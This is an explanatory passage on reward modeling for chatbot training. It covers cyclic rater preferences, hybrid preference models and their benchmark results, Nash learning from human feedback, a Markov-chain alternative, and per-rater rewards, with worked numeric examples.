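This has the same form as the 2016 blade-chest model, but a language model computes the numbers from the text, so the method also works for new answers.

The observed log-odds around the cycle of three answers can be split into reward gaps and a constant cyclic term. Rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 give gaps of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and adding 1.2 to each gives the observed log-odds of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. The combined model therefore predicts every choice correctly, but it doesn't explain what caused the choices, and its rewards still don't show that C has a higher true utility than B.

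Huang and colleagues first tested the model on artificial preferences in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The models first learned to recognize the best answer, which brought accuracy to about 75%, because that gets three of the six pairs right and guessing gets half of the rest. They then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage faster than a general preference model with four numbers per answer and reached a higher final accuracy. The general model failed to capture the cycle when it had only two numbers per answer.

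The gains were smaller on RewardBench 2, a test in which reward models try to pick the best of four answers:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Best general preference model | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The benchmark tests whether a model recognizes good answers, not whether it predicts circular choices, so these gains don't show that cycles matter in real preferences. The gains are also about as large as the effects of small design decisions. Removing one constraint from a version with longer vectors raised its Llama score to 71.2%, above the best standard version. Huang and colleagues emphasize the category of questions with several equally good answers, where the Llama hybrid scored 74.5% and the best alternatives 73.5%. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be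 a single question.

The preference models were also used to train a chatbot through self-play, in which it learns from comparisons between its own answers. With preference models built on Gemma-2B, the full method reached a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with AI judges, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry and 42.1% for the general preference model. But the full method also changed the training schedule, giving the cyclic term no weight in the first round, 29% of its normal weight in the second and 42% in the third, while giving the ordinary reward extra weight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better ranking rather than from modeling cycles.

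The two parts don't separate cleanly in practice either. For the cyclic part to contain no ranking information, its vectors must average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may contain some of the ranking. So developers who keep only the ordinary reward can't assume that it represents everything raters agree on.

### Choosing without a single reward

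Even with a model of cyclic preferences, we still have to decide which answers a chatbot should give. Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a game between two chatbots, where the winner is the one whose answer the rater prefers. The solution is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the solution is to always give that answer. In the cycle, the solution is to give C 40% of the time, A 34% and B 26%.

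Whether this is an improvement depends on how we interpret the choices. If they reflect real preferences, always giving A would be a poor policy, because raters prefer C to A 71% of the time. But if raters just overlooked some features, A is the best answer, and always giving it yields a true utility of 2.3. The Nash mixture yields 2.01, which is hardly better than choosing at random. In that case, the all-features fit would lead to the better decision even though its weights are wrong.

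The Nash solution has a stronger justification when raters simply disagree. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues for raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1. Each rater prefers an answer whose utility is higher by g with probability σ(ηg), so a larger η means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. For large η, always choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward has a distortion of at least about η, while the Nash solution's is at most about η/2. No method that sees only one comparison from each rater can guarantee a lower distortion than the Nash solution.

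Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that the Nash solution is too pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. They propose repeatedly replacing the current answer with a new one. In one version, the probability of moving to an answer is proportional to its probability under the original language model times the odds that raters prefer it to the current answer. If A, B and C are equally likely under the original model, the process eventually produces A 36% of the time, C 33% and B 31%.

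This happens to match the true order, but the method doesn't account for attention. If the rater's weights were (0.4, 0.7, 0.3), top-1 selection would still produce a cycle, and the Markov chain would give A most often, but B would have the higher true utility, 2.7 against 2.6.

Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain, the Nash solution with the usual penalty, and ordinary RLHF give the same result when preferences have no cyclic part. When the cyclic part is small, the first step of either of the first two methods gives nearly the same result as RLHF with each answer's average log-odds as its reward. The second step adds most of the effect of the cycles. Developers who suspect mild cycles could therefore get most of the benefit from two rounds of training.

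### Separate rewards for separate raters

If disagreement is the main problem, developers can fit a reward for each rater or group. In the job-offer example, separate rewards would distinguish the 60% of people who want a recommendation from the 40% who want a list. The chatbot could then offer both, or give each user the kind of answer that similar raters preferred. Fitting a complete model for every user would take too much data, so most methods learn shared features and estimate only a few numbers per person, as Barreto and colleagues did.

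Fitting a separate reward for each rater can't explain cycles in a single rater's choices, or all cycles in a group's. The cycle among the three answers is stronger than any mixture of consistent rankings can produce, so separate rewards would leave part of it unexplained even if each one used all the features.

Developers also need more than one comparison from each rater. Answers P and Q will each win 50% of the time if everyone is indifferent between them, but also if half the raters strongly prefer P and the other half Q. Asking everyone twice helps distinguish these cases, because indifferent raters will repeat their choice only about half the time, while those with strong preferences nearly always will. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, although one is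 not. They also warn that tailoring answers to each user can reinforce existing views and narrow the information people see.
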